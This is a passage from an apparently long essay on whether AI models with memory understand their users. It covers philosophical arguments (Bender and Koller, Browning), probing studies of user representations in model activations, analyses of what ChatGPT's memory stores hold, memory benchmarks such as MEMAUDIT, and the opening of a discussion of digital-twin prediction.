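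Some of his reasons now look weak. He doubted that developers could close the gap by building larger models, partly because he estimated that the necessary training would cost about a billion dollars, which seemed infeasible. His account of understanding doesn't depend on that forecast. Its main difficulty is that "similar enough" needs a standard. In Ruth's case, a reasonable standard would be whether the system has some internal state that connects her late nights with the audit, so that a change in one alters its predictions about the other.

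### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding patterns but has never seen anything on land. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and begins to answer one castaway in place of the other. Small talk goes well. Then the castaway reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. The argument behind the story is this:

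1. The meaning of an expression lies in its relation to something outside language, in particular to what a speaker intends to convey by it.
2. A language model learns from form alone, meaning the strings of words that people have written.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by studying only one side of it.
4. Therefore a model that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning.

Moore rejects premise 1 because he doesn't think the meaning of words is separate from how people use them. Premise 2 described the text-only models of 2020 well, but it fits today's assistants less well because many of them, including the one that put Willison's dog in a pelican costume, also process images. Moore notes that Bender and Koller allow for some meaning in a model that connects words with pictures.

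Premise 3 is the most doubtful. People write for reasons, and representing those reasons often helps to predict what they will write next. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, and David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. A model that continues the story well has to keep track of what both of them want. Bonard gives a similar reply to the complaint that an LLM's only goal is to complete text. During training, a network might learn to infer what writers intend because that is the easiest way to predict their words.

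Bonard illustrates this kind of inference with a conversation about a party. Adrien asks whether Joe brought any beer, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Her words don't literally mean no, so Adrien has to infer it by assuming that she is trying to be relevant. When Bonard gave ChatGPT-3.5 the example, it answered that Joe had probably not brought any beer. Bonard adds that it may have been lucky, and one correct answer doesn't prove much. But if predicting text can teach a model this kind of inference, then text carries more information about the other side of the relation than premise 3 allows.

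A memory of the user affects this argument more than the others. The octopus has no contact with sticks or bears, but it does have contact with the castaway. Likewise, when the subject is Ruth, the assistant is exchanging messages with the person it is talking about. If she complains that its recipes take too long, her complaint is an instance of the impatience that a note in the store might record. If the assistant infers that she lives alone and she corrects it, something outside the text has shown that the inference was wrong. For this one subject, then, it is misleading to say that the assistant has access only to form.

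This contact is limited, however. Ruth's office, her manager and the last train home reach the assistant mainly as words, though an agent that reads her mail also has the time she sent each message. Her corrections change only the assistant's stored notes. If she says "The audit is over", the note about the audit changes, but the parameters, which contain whatever the model has learned about what audits are, stay the same. Memory gives the model new facts about Ruth and occasionally a private meaning, as when she explains that by "late" she means after nine, but it does not improve the model's grasp of the rest of the language.

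### Browning's persons and their commitments

In *Personhood and AI* (2023), the philosopher Jacob Browning argues that understanding us requires more than cleverness. His reasoning comes down to something like this:

1. To understand us in the way that we understand one another, a speaker has to take part in social life as a person.
2. A person acts autonomously, responds to norms and is culpable for what they do.
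3. Language models do none of this, as their dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness show.
4. Therefore language models do not understand us.

If premise 3 is read as a claim about behaviour, its truth depends on which model one tests, when, and whether the model has memory. An assistant with a memory store can tell Ruth on Monday that it will ask on Friday how the audit went, and then do so. It can also notice that today's advice contradicts last month's and mention the change. Some of the inconsistency that Browning complains of was due to forgetting.

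In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) defends a related view, that making a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge what you say, sanction you, and stop treating you as entitled to say it. A language model's words enter this practice, but humans do all the judging and bear all the responsibility. Better behaviour from more capable models would not change that, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. If the assistant forgets to ask about the audit, Ruth can complain and it can apologise, but it has nothing to lose, and if she cancels her subscription, the loss falls on the company.

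This seems right about commitments, at least for present assistants, but it is less clear that understanding Ruth requires commitments. The biographer owes her dead subject nothing, and the swindler honours no commitment to the widow, yet both can grasp a person's reasons. Browning and Fenoglio therefore have an argument against assistants having interpersonal knowledge, in line with Benton's Encounter condition. Their argument doesn't apply to recall, individual prediction or, as the two cases suggest, a grasp of Ruth's reasons.

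### Looking for the user inside the network

Several of these replies assume that a model contains more than a store of phrases. Weizenbaum could expose ELIZA's tricks by pointing to its code. Nobody can read an LLM in the same way, because no programmer decides what each of its parameters does. Researchers have found partial substitutes for reading the code, and the simplest is the linear probe.

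As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model that anyone can download from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. To build a probe for whether the user is over sixty, say, researchers run the model on many conversations for which they know the answer. They record the activations, $h$, and then fit a weight to each entry so that the weighted sum predicts the answer:

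$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The model stays the same. If the probe does well on new conversations, the activations contain the information in a simple form. The weights $w$ also give a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can move $h$ in that direction, by replacing it with $h + \alpha w$, and see whether the model answers as if the user were older.

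A probe can also score highly for dull reasons, if it picks up something that is obvious from the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what a simple predictor achieves from surface features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

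One of Garg's cases is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Players flip each other's discs, so working out the position requires tracking the effects of every move. A predictor that knows who placed each disc but ignores the flips gets about 81 percent of squares right. A linear probe on the network's activations gets 98.6 percent, which closes about 92 percent of the gap between that predictor and perfect accuracy. Garg finds a similar but less complete result for the coordinates of places around the world in Llama-2, a language model.

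These results count against premise 3 of Bender and Koller's argument, because a network trained on strings of symbols can acquire a structure that matches something the strings are about. Bender and Koller could still reply that matching something is not enough to represent it, just as a map with no labels does not yet represent any particular place.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to study a chatbot's estimate of its user. They had two language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an early chatbot model from Meta, as it processed the conversations. The table compares the accuracy of the probes they used to read the estimate with the accuracy Garg later achieved by counting words and letter sequences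 in the same conversations.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Garg's predictor, wording only | Probe on activations (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The probes are only slightly more accurate than the word counts, so their accuracy is very weak evidence that the model forms an estimate of its user. The role-played users' own wording revealed the answer. Garg adds that the figures don't rule out such an estimate either. Settling the question would take conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the answer.

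Altering the activations gives better evidence, since a predictor based on word counts can't explain why changing a model's internal state should change its replies. Chen's group did this with a second set of probes, which had accuracies of 91 to 96 percent. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up on several openly available chatbots, Chen, Wu and colleagues report that such interventions controlled both the style and the content of the answers, and that the estimate of the user appears to causally affect the chatbots' responses.

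However, a model can contain information without using it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small Llama model whose activations encoded the user's age, but which rarely acknowledged the age or acted on it.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked the internal state to behaviour more directly. They wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics but differed in small cues, such as slang or a mention of a festival. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. For each pair, they measured how far the model's activations differed and how far its recommendations differed. In five models, the two differences were often correlated, by as much as 0.87, but the relationship was weak where a cue did not change the recommendations. Removing the direction associated with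 a cue from the activations suppressed its influence on the films for some models and some attributes. This often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which occasionally made the stereotyping worse.

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o generate those conversations, and invented users may be a poor guide to real ones. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked partly with conversations from actual chatbot users. After each one they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, education and emotional state. They then trained a method to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, so that the copy would give the same answers. If $A$ compresses the activations and $B$ writes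 the result into the copy, then:

$$v = A h, \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{copy}} = h_{\text{copy}} + B v$$

The copy has no other source of information about the user, so anything it gets right about them must have come through $v$. Researchers can also edit $v$. For instance, changing the inferred income from middle to low moved a model's travel suggestions towards cheaper options. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits of this kind switched the model's answer about the targeted attribute 78 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random changes of the same size. The targeted edits also switched answers about the other attributes 37 percent of the time, so they were not very precise.

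The experiment also casts doubt on much of the earlier work. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts in which the user states or plainly hints at an attribute. These probes scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only between 0.39 and 0.43 on the natural conversations. A model seems to do something rather different when a user says she is a pensioner than when it has to infer this from her remarks about the garden.

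These numbers represent the model's assumptions about the user, which may be wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on conversations with real people who had reported their gender in a survey. They trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the activations of the first. They inferred which gender the first model assumed by asking it to write, for example, the user's obituary. The decoder's answer matched the first model's assumption 73 percent of the time, but matched the gender the person had reported only 61 percent.

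A wrong picture of the user can persist in large commercial models too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The researchers translated the model's activations into sentences and found repeated references to the user's first language being Russian. These began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The translation method often invents details, so it would be weak evidence alone. But it led the team to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which explained the error. This is a good example of the mistakes Moore warned machines would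 make, which we would not know about unless we could examine their representations.

The evidence from inside models is a much better reply to Block than to Searle. In Block's machine, each reply is stored in its own table entry. If someone changed the entry for a question about holidays, the replies about restaurants and clothes would stay the same, because nothing in the table represents the user's income and affects all of these replies. The experiments of Choi, Holmov and their colleagues suggest that language models contain shared states of this kind. A single edit shifts answers to many questions about the user, including questions phrased in ways the researchers never used in training. Block objected that good replies might come from the wrong sort of process, and these experiments provide direct evidence about the process.

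Searle could accept all of these findings. Suppose the rulebook tells the man in the room to write a number on a slip after reading Ruth's message, and to consult that slip at a hundred later steps. Changing the number would change all his replies about holidays, restaurants and clothes. The slip would be an internal representation of her income by every test these researchers apply, but the man would understand no more than before. Searle's premises concern what any set of computational states could amount to, so discovering which states a model has does not challenge them. The findings do slightly strengthen the reply that the whole system understands, since its defenders can now point to parts of the system that keep track of a user.

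Those parts track fairly crude information. Holmov and colleagues found that their 128 numbers were much alike for every user, with only about a fifth of the pattern specific to the person. The rest described a default user who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the models assigned these attributes with little confidence. Most of the attributes in these studies, such as age, gender and education, describe a type of person, so accurate estimates of Ruth's would also fit many other women. To find a representation of Ruth herself, researchers would have to locate whatever encodes the unfinished audit, change it, and see whether the model's predictions about her evenings and sleep also changed.

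Holmov and colleagues suggest testing whether their compressed estimate could last from one turn to the next, as a memory that someone could inspect and edit. Current assistants keep their lasting record outside the model, so if the note about the late nights no longer mentions the audit, the activations may contain nothing about it for a probe to find.

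## What the stored memories contain, and how much of the user they preserve

The record an assistant keeps outside the model is easier to study than the model's activations, because it consists of ordinary sentences and users can ask for a copy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to the personal data a company holds about them, and more than a thousand ChatGPT users have given copies of their files to researchers. The claim of recall can first be checked against these files, because an assistant can reproduce what a user told it months ago only if some trace of it was kept.

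### What ChatGPT wrote down

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied ChatGPT data exports donated by 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each donor had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. A third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and the export records each call. The researchers traced each of these calls back to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 donors. Even in conversations where ChatGPT saved something, which totalled 22,971 exchanges, it saved only about one entry for every eleven exchanges.

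Explicit instructions to remember something were rare in the donated files, although OpenAI has said that this saved list relied on strong cues. The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases like "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found them behind only 84 entries, or 4 percent. The phrases they list are in English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed half of them, ChatGPT would still have written more than nine in ten entries without being asked.

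Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label any state of mind that each entry referred to. They took the seven categories from research on how young children come to understand other people. The model assigned at least one category to 52 percent of entries. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and they agreed with each other 96 percent of the time and with the model 93 percent of the time.

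Some of these entries are intimate. One records that the user has been lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that the user fears failure, especially in major career decisions. But 73 percent of the psychological entries are classed as "desires", which include preferences as well as hopes and goals, so a liking for bullet points would count. Emotions appear in 14 percent of the psychological entries and beliefs in 11 percent. The entries therefore mainly record what people want, and the labels don't show how often they also record why.

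The model also labeled 28 percent of entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7 percent as containing data that the regulation specially protects, most often about health. These labels are less reliable, since the researchers agreed with only 74 percent of them in a sample. Still, 35 percent of the donors with memories had health information stored, although OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks.

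The memories in a larger collection seem more ordinary. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65 percent held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as "User is building a React app with TanStack Query." Names appeared in 14.6 percent, and occupations, employers or similar economic details in 5.8 percent. A few entries were alarming, including one that contained a student's database password and others that listed medicines with their doses. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Only 0.6 percent of entries showed any sign that the user had asked for them. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and Garimella warns that the results may not be fully correct. The figure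 for unrequested entries is believable, though, because it is close to the earlier one, which came from a different method and different users.

The collection averages about sixteen notes per person. That can be enough to identify someone and seriously threaten their privacy, even if the notes contain hardly any understanding of them. In Garimella's example, the notes record that a user comes from Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP and has a pregnant wife named Maria. A stranger could probably find him in two searches with these details, but would learn very little from them about how he feels about the baby or whether he would take a job in Munich.

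Neither study measured directly how much the notes leave out. Dash and colleagues came closest, by getting openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. They then ran the imitators on users' other messages too, including many for which ChatGPT had saved nothing, and calculated how much one set of notes, $Y$, adds to another, $X$:

$$IG(Y \mid X) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\,\max_{x \in X}\,\max\bigl(0, \cos(e(y), e(x))\bigr)$$

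Here $e$ converts a note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists, and $\cos$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The formula finds the nearest note in $X$ for every note in $Y$, and the result is near 0 if every note in $Y$ has a close match. The imitators' notes scored about 0.46 against ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT's scored only about 0.1 against theirs. The conversations evidently contained much that ChatGPT had not saved. However, the formula gives trivial and important new facts equal weight, so some of the difference may not matter.

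Both collections consist of entries from the saved list. The synthesised memories that ChatGPT now relies on may well keep more about the user. They also involve more rewriting, so it is more important to know whether a memory is faithful to its source.

### Grounded in the conversation, true of the person

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memories are "directly grounded in user context". This sounds like a count of accurate memories, but the number is an average of word overlap. For each entry, they calculated the share of its words that also appear in the user's text:

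$$\text{exact match} = \frac{\text{words of the entry found in the text}}{\text{words in the entry}}$$

The average was 47 percent when the researchers compared each entry only with the message that prompted it, and 63 percent when they used all the user's messages in that conversation. It rose to 70 percent when they added memories from the same conversation and to 84 percent when they added memories from earlier ones. The last two comparisons partly check ChatGPT's notes against its other notes, so an error that it repeats will look well grounded.

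A false memory can also score high on word overlap. Suppose Ruth, the user who works until ten, writes, "My sister is vegetarian", and the assistant records "User is vegetarian." The entry is false, but it scores 100 percent because "is" and "vegetarian" come from her message and "user" will be in almost any earlier note.

In their other, better test, the researchers gave GPT-4o each entry and the user's text and asked how well the text supported the entry. GPT-4o rated 77 percent of entries as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14 percent as following logically from it, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. These figures also use the longest context, but the average rating fell only from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when the model was given only the user's messages in the conversation. Two researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with the model about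 94 percent of the time. ChatGPT's entries thus seem mostly faithful to what users type.

The exceptions show how ChatGPT can slightly extend a user's words and store the result as a fact about them. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked for cheap meals that would provide more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

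A faithful note matches the conversation, but it can still be false, because people type many things that aren't true of them. They joke, try out an opinion, write a letter on behalf of a parent, or describe a quarrel minutes after it. GPT-4o gave its top rating to an entry recording that the user has "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The entry matches the conversation nearly perfectly, but we learn little from it about the user except that they have been changing an imaginary constitution.

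A note can also be rated unsupported when it is true. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated this note unsupported because it had no access to the file, but the name was probably correct. Researchers would have to show the entries to the people they describe to find out how many are true. Even then, donors could judge only the entries on the list, and would have to think hard to notice what was missing.

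### Asking questions about the past

Developers usually test recall by giving an assistant a long history and then asking about it. They know what the history contains, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, established the method. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, contains questions about conversations that span many sessions. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, followed with questions that require an assistant to combine information from several sessions, reason about dates and notice when a later remark has replaced an earlier one. It also includes questions whose answers are not in the history. To be marked right on these, the assistant must say that the answer is missing.

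OpenAI tests its own memory in a similar way. To check that facts carry forward, the company gives the model a prompt it can't answer well without a fact about the user, such as the diver's question about "my underwater photography setup." The response passes if it uses the relevant facts correctly. According to razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*, the success rate for facts rose from 67.9 percent with the 2025 system to 82.8 percent with the 2026 one, and the rate for preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent.

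A high score on facts is informative. For the diver to get the right part, the system has to keep the camera's name through extraction and consolidation, retrieve it, and use it in the answer. If any step failed, the diver would get a general shopping list. The model is also unlikely to guess the right camera, because there are many.

Guessing helps more with preferences. In OpenAI's example, a vegetarian asks for meal-prep ideas. A model that suggests lentil soup and roasted vegetables to everybody will pass some of these tests without remembering anyone. The score would be more informative if it were compared with the same model's score with memory switched off, because the difference shows what memory contributes.

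Even a perfect score would cover only the facts that testers thought to ask about. An assistant might correctly answer every question about Ruth's job, diet and holiday plans from a store that also wrongly describes her as a nurse, because of a letter she once drafted for a friend. Testers would find the mistake only if a question touched on it. Someone has to read the store to see how much of a person it preserves and how much it gets wrong.

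### Reconstructing a user from the store

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 50 simulated users, whose traits are known in advance because the researchers invented them. Each user is an LLM with a detailed biography and 31 hidden traits: seven concern the user's skills, seven their knowledge, seven past episodes that had a lasting effect on them, five how they see themselves, and five how they like to be helped. One user, for instance, wants firm correction when something is wrong, and another has a working knowledge of the roads in his area.

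Each trait has its own task, in which the user asks an assistant for ordinary help. The task must let the trait show without naming it. For example, a task meant to reveal how someone decides when to call in an expert might have the user say that a problem looks too big for a simple fix and ask how to handle it. A second model is given the task but not the trait, and predicts what the task is meant to reveal. If the wording gives the trait away, another model rewrites the task.

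The simulated user and the assistant then talk until the user is satisfied or they have exchanged 25 turns. The assistant keeps its memory through all 31 tasks and starts afresh with the next user. Ma and colleagues describe the process as a chain in which each step can lose something:

$$u \;\to\; e \;\to\; m \;\to\; \hat{u}$$

The user's hidden traits, $u$, show up partly in the conversations as evidence, $e$. The memory system keeps some of this evidence in its final store, $m$. Another model, the reader, then tries to describe each trait in at most fifteen words, using only the store and not the conversations. Its descriptions together form the estimate $\hat{u}$.

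An LLM judge compares each description with the truth and gives it a score, $s_i$, of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Because some categories contain more traits than others, the researchers average within each category first:

$$B = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} s_i$$

where $n_c$ is the number of traits in category $c$. They calculate $B$ once with the reader seeing the whole store, and again with it seeing only the five items that the system's own search returns for each trait.

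The study compared an assistant without memory to four assistants with memory. One of the four kept every message word for word. The other three used A-Mem, which writes notes and links them to each other; Mem0, which extracts short facts and merges them; and Mem-T, which uses a small model trained to manage a memory store.

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Whole store | Top five items | Preferences, top five | Past episodes, top five |
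|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – | – | – |
| Every message kept | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Mem-T | 99.9% | too large to compare | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

The assistant with no memory completed as many tasks as the others, and a separate LLM judge gave it nearly as high a preference score, at 4.59 out of 5 against 4.62 to 4.66. Only six of 7,750 conversations failed, most of them requests to rewrite a short text in which the user kept asking for less generic wording until the turns ran out. Its success isn't surprising, because the tasks are self-contained and a user can supply any missing detail on the spot. Satisfied users and finished tasks are therefore no evidence that an assistant has remembered anything. OpenAI's question about the diver's setup is a better test of memory,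 because an assistant without memory would fail it.

The scores for the whole store depend on more than what the systems kept, so 0.62 doesn't mean that they lost 38 percent of the user. One of them kept every message, and so lost nothing that the user said, but it also scored 0.62. Its missing 0.38 must have another cause. The user may never have revealed the trait, the reader may have failed to infer it, or the judge may have marked a fair description too harshly.

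Ma and colleagues tried to separate these causes. When the store held every message, the reader recovered 982 of the 1,550 traits, counting a score of at least 0.75 as recovery. In 87 other cases, the evidence never came out in conversation. In the remaining 481, a judge found enough evidence in the conversation, but the reader still got the trait wrong. The researchers label these "memory failures", which is misleading because the record was complete and the reader failed to interpret it. The judge may also have been generous about what counted as enough evidence. When people checked 30 cases with this label, sampled from across the experiment, they confirmed that the user had revealed the trait in 22.

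The near-tie also suggests that turning conversations into notes through extraction and consolidation did very little harm here, less than one would expect from the story of Ruth's vanished audit. However, these users had only 31 conversations of two or three turns each, so the systems had little need to merge or discard anything. They would have to compress much more for someone who chats every day for a year.

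The loss is clearer at retrieval. When the reader received five items instead of the whole store, the number of recovered traits fell from 982 to 682 for the system that kept every message, and from 950 to 769 for A-Mem. Mem-T's store averaged 471 items of about a thousand characters each. For most users, this was more than the reader could take in at once, so Ma and colleagues don't treat Mem-T's whole-store score of 0.13 as comparable.

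Retrieval failed, for example, with the man who knows his local roads. He had asked for help ordering several stops so that he wouldn't get stuck on the wrong side of town. When the reader was given each system's whole store, it could tell from three of them that he knew the routes around Batavia or the order of towns in western New York. For the second test, each system searched its store with the query "What best describes the user's geographic_knowledge?" A-Mem returned remarks about how he likes his messages to customers worded, and the reader answered "unknown".

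But a driver wouldn't phrase a request like that. If he asked about his deliveries again, he would use words like "stops" and "town", and the search would have a better chance of finding the old conversation. The top-five scores therefore show how well a system can retrieve an abstract description of its user, and it may do better on everyday requests. The scores matter more when an assistant has to apply what it learned in one part of someone's life to another, where the words no longer match.

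Other features of the design make the scores too high. The researchers say the results are upper bounds because they chose traits on which each user had a definite position. They also instructed the simulated users to volunteer relevant stories from their past, which not everyone does with a chatbot. The scores also depend somewhat on the judge. They fell by roughly 0.03 to 0.07 when two of Anthropic's Claude models were the judges, although the best system in each test stayed the same.

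### Why past episodes are harder than preferences

Scores in the experiment differed most by kind of trait. From the top five items, the reader reconstructed preferences about help at 0.72 to 0.74 but past episodes at only 0.23 to 0.35. Poor retrieval explains only part of this gap, because even with the whole store available, the three comparable systems scored 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences and 0.42 to 0.45 on episodes.

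Preferences are easy to capture because people state them while they are being helped. Someone who wants a shorter answer says so, and will probably say so again next week. An episode may come up only once. The hidden trait also usually includes what the episode led to or meant for the person, so describing it correctly takes more than saying what happened. Ma and colleagues call this a problem of binding, in which the store may contain the event but not its connection to the consequence.

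One case follows a schoolchild whose hidden trait is that she "realized questions help more than pretending". In her biography, she realised this during a journal assignment, after reading about a girl who had moved to California, and the lesson stayed with her in maths and science. She brings the assistant a school worksheet about a reading. She feels she should already know the answer, and wants a good way to handle being confused instead of guessing.

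In the conversation with A-Mem's assistant, she says she feels dumb for not knowing right away and asks for something short to say in her head. The assistant offers a few lines, and she likes the one about not having to know it yet, only having to find it, because it is less mean to her.

The reader then tried to work out her moment of clarity from each store. From A-Mem's notes, it concluded that answering first and then finding a quotation stops her from freezing. From the complete record of messages, it concluded that she gets clarity from concrete examples and marked clues. Both answers scored 0.25. Its answer from Mem0's facts, that she realised step-by-step plans make school tasks manageable, scored 0. From what it could read of Mem-T's store, it picked the wrong event, a mistake with a tide chart that led to safer trips to the beach.

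Ma and colleagues conclude that the systems remembered the worksheet but missed what it meant to the girl. The answers are indeed all about technique, but the systems may not have had a real chance to do better. In the quoted remarks, she never mentions California, the journal or asking anyone a question. "I don't have to know it yet" is a kinder thought than "I should know this", but it isn't the same thought as "asking is better than pretending". A good teacher who overheard only this conversation might not have guessed it either. But the teacher could have asked her whether she ever puts her hand up in class, whereas the assistant gave her the phrase she wanted and finished the task.

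The low scores for episodes partly reflect poor storage and retrieval, but also that an assistant can help someone with a worksheet without learning why it upsets them. An assistant that only completes tasks will collect plenty of evidence about how its users like their answers, but less about what shaped those users, however good its memory is.

### When the user changes

The simulated users in this experiment keep the same 31 traits throughout. Real people change, so memories that were accurate in March may be misleading by October. OpenAI tests whether memory stays current by using prompts whose right answers change over time. Even the 2026 system fails about a quarter of them.

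OpenAI illustrates the older system's failure with a user who has returned to California from Singapore and wants take-out that evening. The assistant explains that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's. The reply is useless because the user is no longer in Singapore. The memory would still score full marks on a test of grounding, or on a question about where the user had said they were, because the user did say they were in Singapore.

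The system can record a change with no set date only if the user mentions it, and it then has to remove or revise the old note as well as write a new one. Suppose Ruth says in spring that she has given up meat, and in autumn that she has started eating chicken again. If the system only adds the second remark, the store contains both. In a search that compares meanings, both will match a question about supper well, because the search doesn't take into account which is later. The search can therefore keep returning the outdated note for as long as it is stored. Some benchmarks now test for this. Ma and colleagues mention *From Recall to Forgetting*, by Uddin and colleagues (2026), which penalises systems for using obsolete memories.

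Users can do some of the revising themselves on ChatGPT's summary page. Deleting an old conversation is less dependable because, as Garimella points out, it does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it. Users also have to notice a wrong entry before they can correct it, and they usually notice it after it has spoiled an answer.

The hardest changes are those that make several notes out of date at once. Suppose the store records that Ruth works as an accountant, is saving for a flat, goes skiing every January, likes a certain expensive restaurant and is willing to put her savings into shares. In October she mentions that she has lost her job. A system that replaces "works as an accountant" with "is looking for work" has updated that note correctly and would pass any test that asked about her employment. But it has left the other notes unchanged, so when she asks the next week where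 to have her birthday dinner and what to do with her savings, it suggests the expensive restaurant and shares.

None of those notes mentions her job, so a search for contradictions would find no problem. They are out of date because they depended on her income, which paid for the skiing and made it reasonable to take risks with her savings. A proper test would tell the assistant about the lost job, then ask about the savings and the holiday without mentioning the job again. It should also ask about something the job doesn't affect, such as whether she likes spicy food, so that a system can't pass by discarding everything it had stored. To do well, the system would need to have stored these dependencies or be able to infer them from its notes. The results for past episodes suggest that today's memory systems are worst at preserving such connections between an event and its consequences.

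## Whether a model can predict and explain one particular person

Even if a memory store kept everything important about Ruth, including the audit and what depends on it, an assistant might be unable to work out what she would do in a situation she had never mentioned, or why. Researchers study this ability with digital twins, which are LLMs given data about one real person and told to answer new questions as that person would. The researchers ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

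Digital twins usually have better information about a person than assistants do. The twins in the main experiments had hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a two-hour interview, whereas ChatGPT had about sixteen stored notes on each user in Garimella's study. If a model can't predict someone from the survey answers or the interview, it probably can't do so from sixteen notes.

### How a high score can mean very little

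Nine in ten people like Ruth would refuse the Sunday work call, so a program that predicts "refuse" for all of them scores 90 percent without being able to tell them apart. It is wrong only about those who would take the call, and for them it would have helped to know something about the individual.

Questions with a rating scale make this worse, because researchers usually give credit for near misses:

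$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. If people's answers are spread evenly across the scale, a twin that always answers 4 scores 0.71 on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting personality scores from people's own writing. The models' average error was often low, but many of their predictions were close to what they would have predicted for anyone.

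Three comparisons help to correct for this. The first is chance, the score that random answers would get. The second is the demographic baseline, the score for predictions based only on a person's demographic traits. The third is the person's own consistency, or retest score, which researchers measure by repeating the questions a couple of weeks later. People often change their answers, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match them every time.

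A single formula covers all three, and it has the same form as the one Garg uses for probes:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose an assistant correctly predicts 92 percent of answers to yes-or-no questions like the one about Sunday calls. That is 84 percent of the way from chance (50 percent) to a perfect score. But if demographics alone predict 90 percent of answers, and people repeat their own answers 94 percent of the time, the assistant is only halfway from the demographic prediction to that 94 percent. The second calculation is the relevant one for judging whether it knows Ruth.

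The retest score is a benchmark more than a strict limit, since a predictor can exceed it. Someone who accepts four invitations in five, more or less at random, will agree with her own earlier answer 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a friend who always predicts that she will accept will be right 80 percent of the time.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually broad test of individual prediction in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The participants were Americans who had already spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering 500 questions for an earlier project. Of these, 279 came from personality tests, 85 came from tests of cognitive ability and 14 were about demographics. The rest covered economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and whether the person would buy various products at a given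 price. Each participant's digital twin received all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

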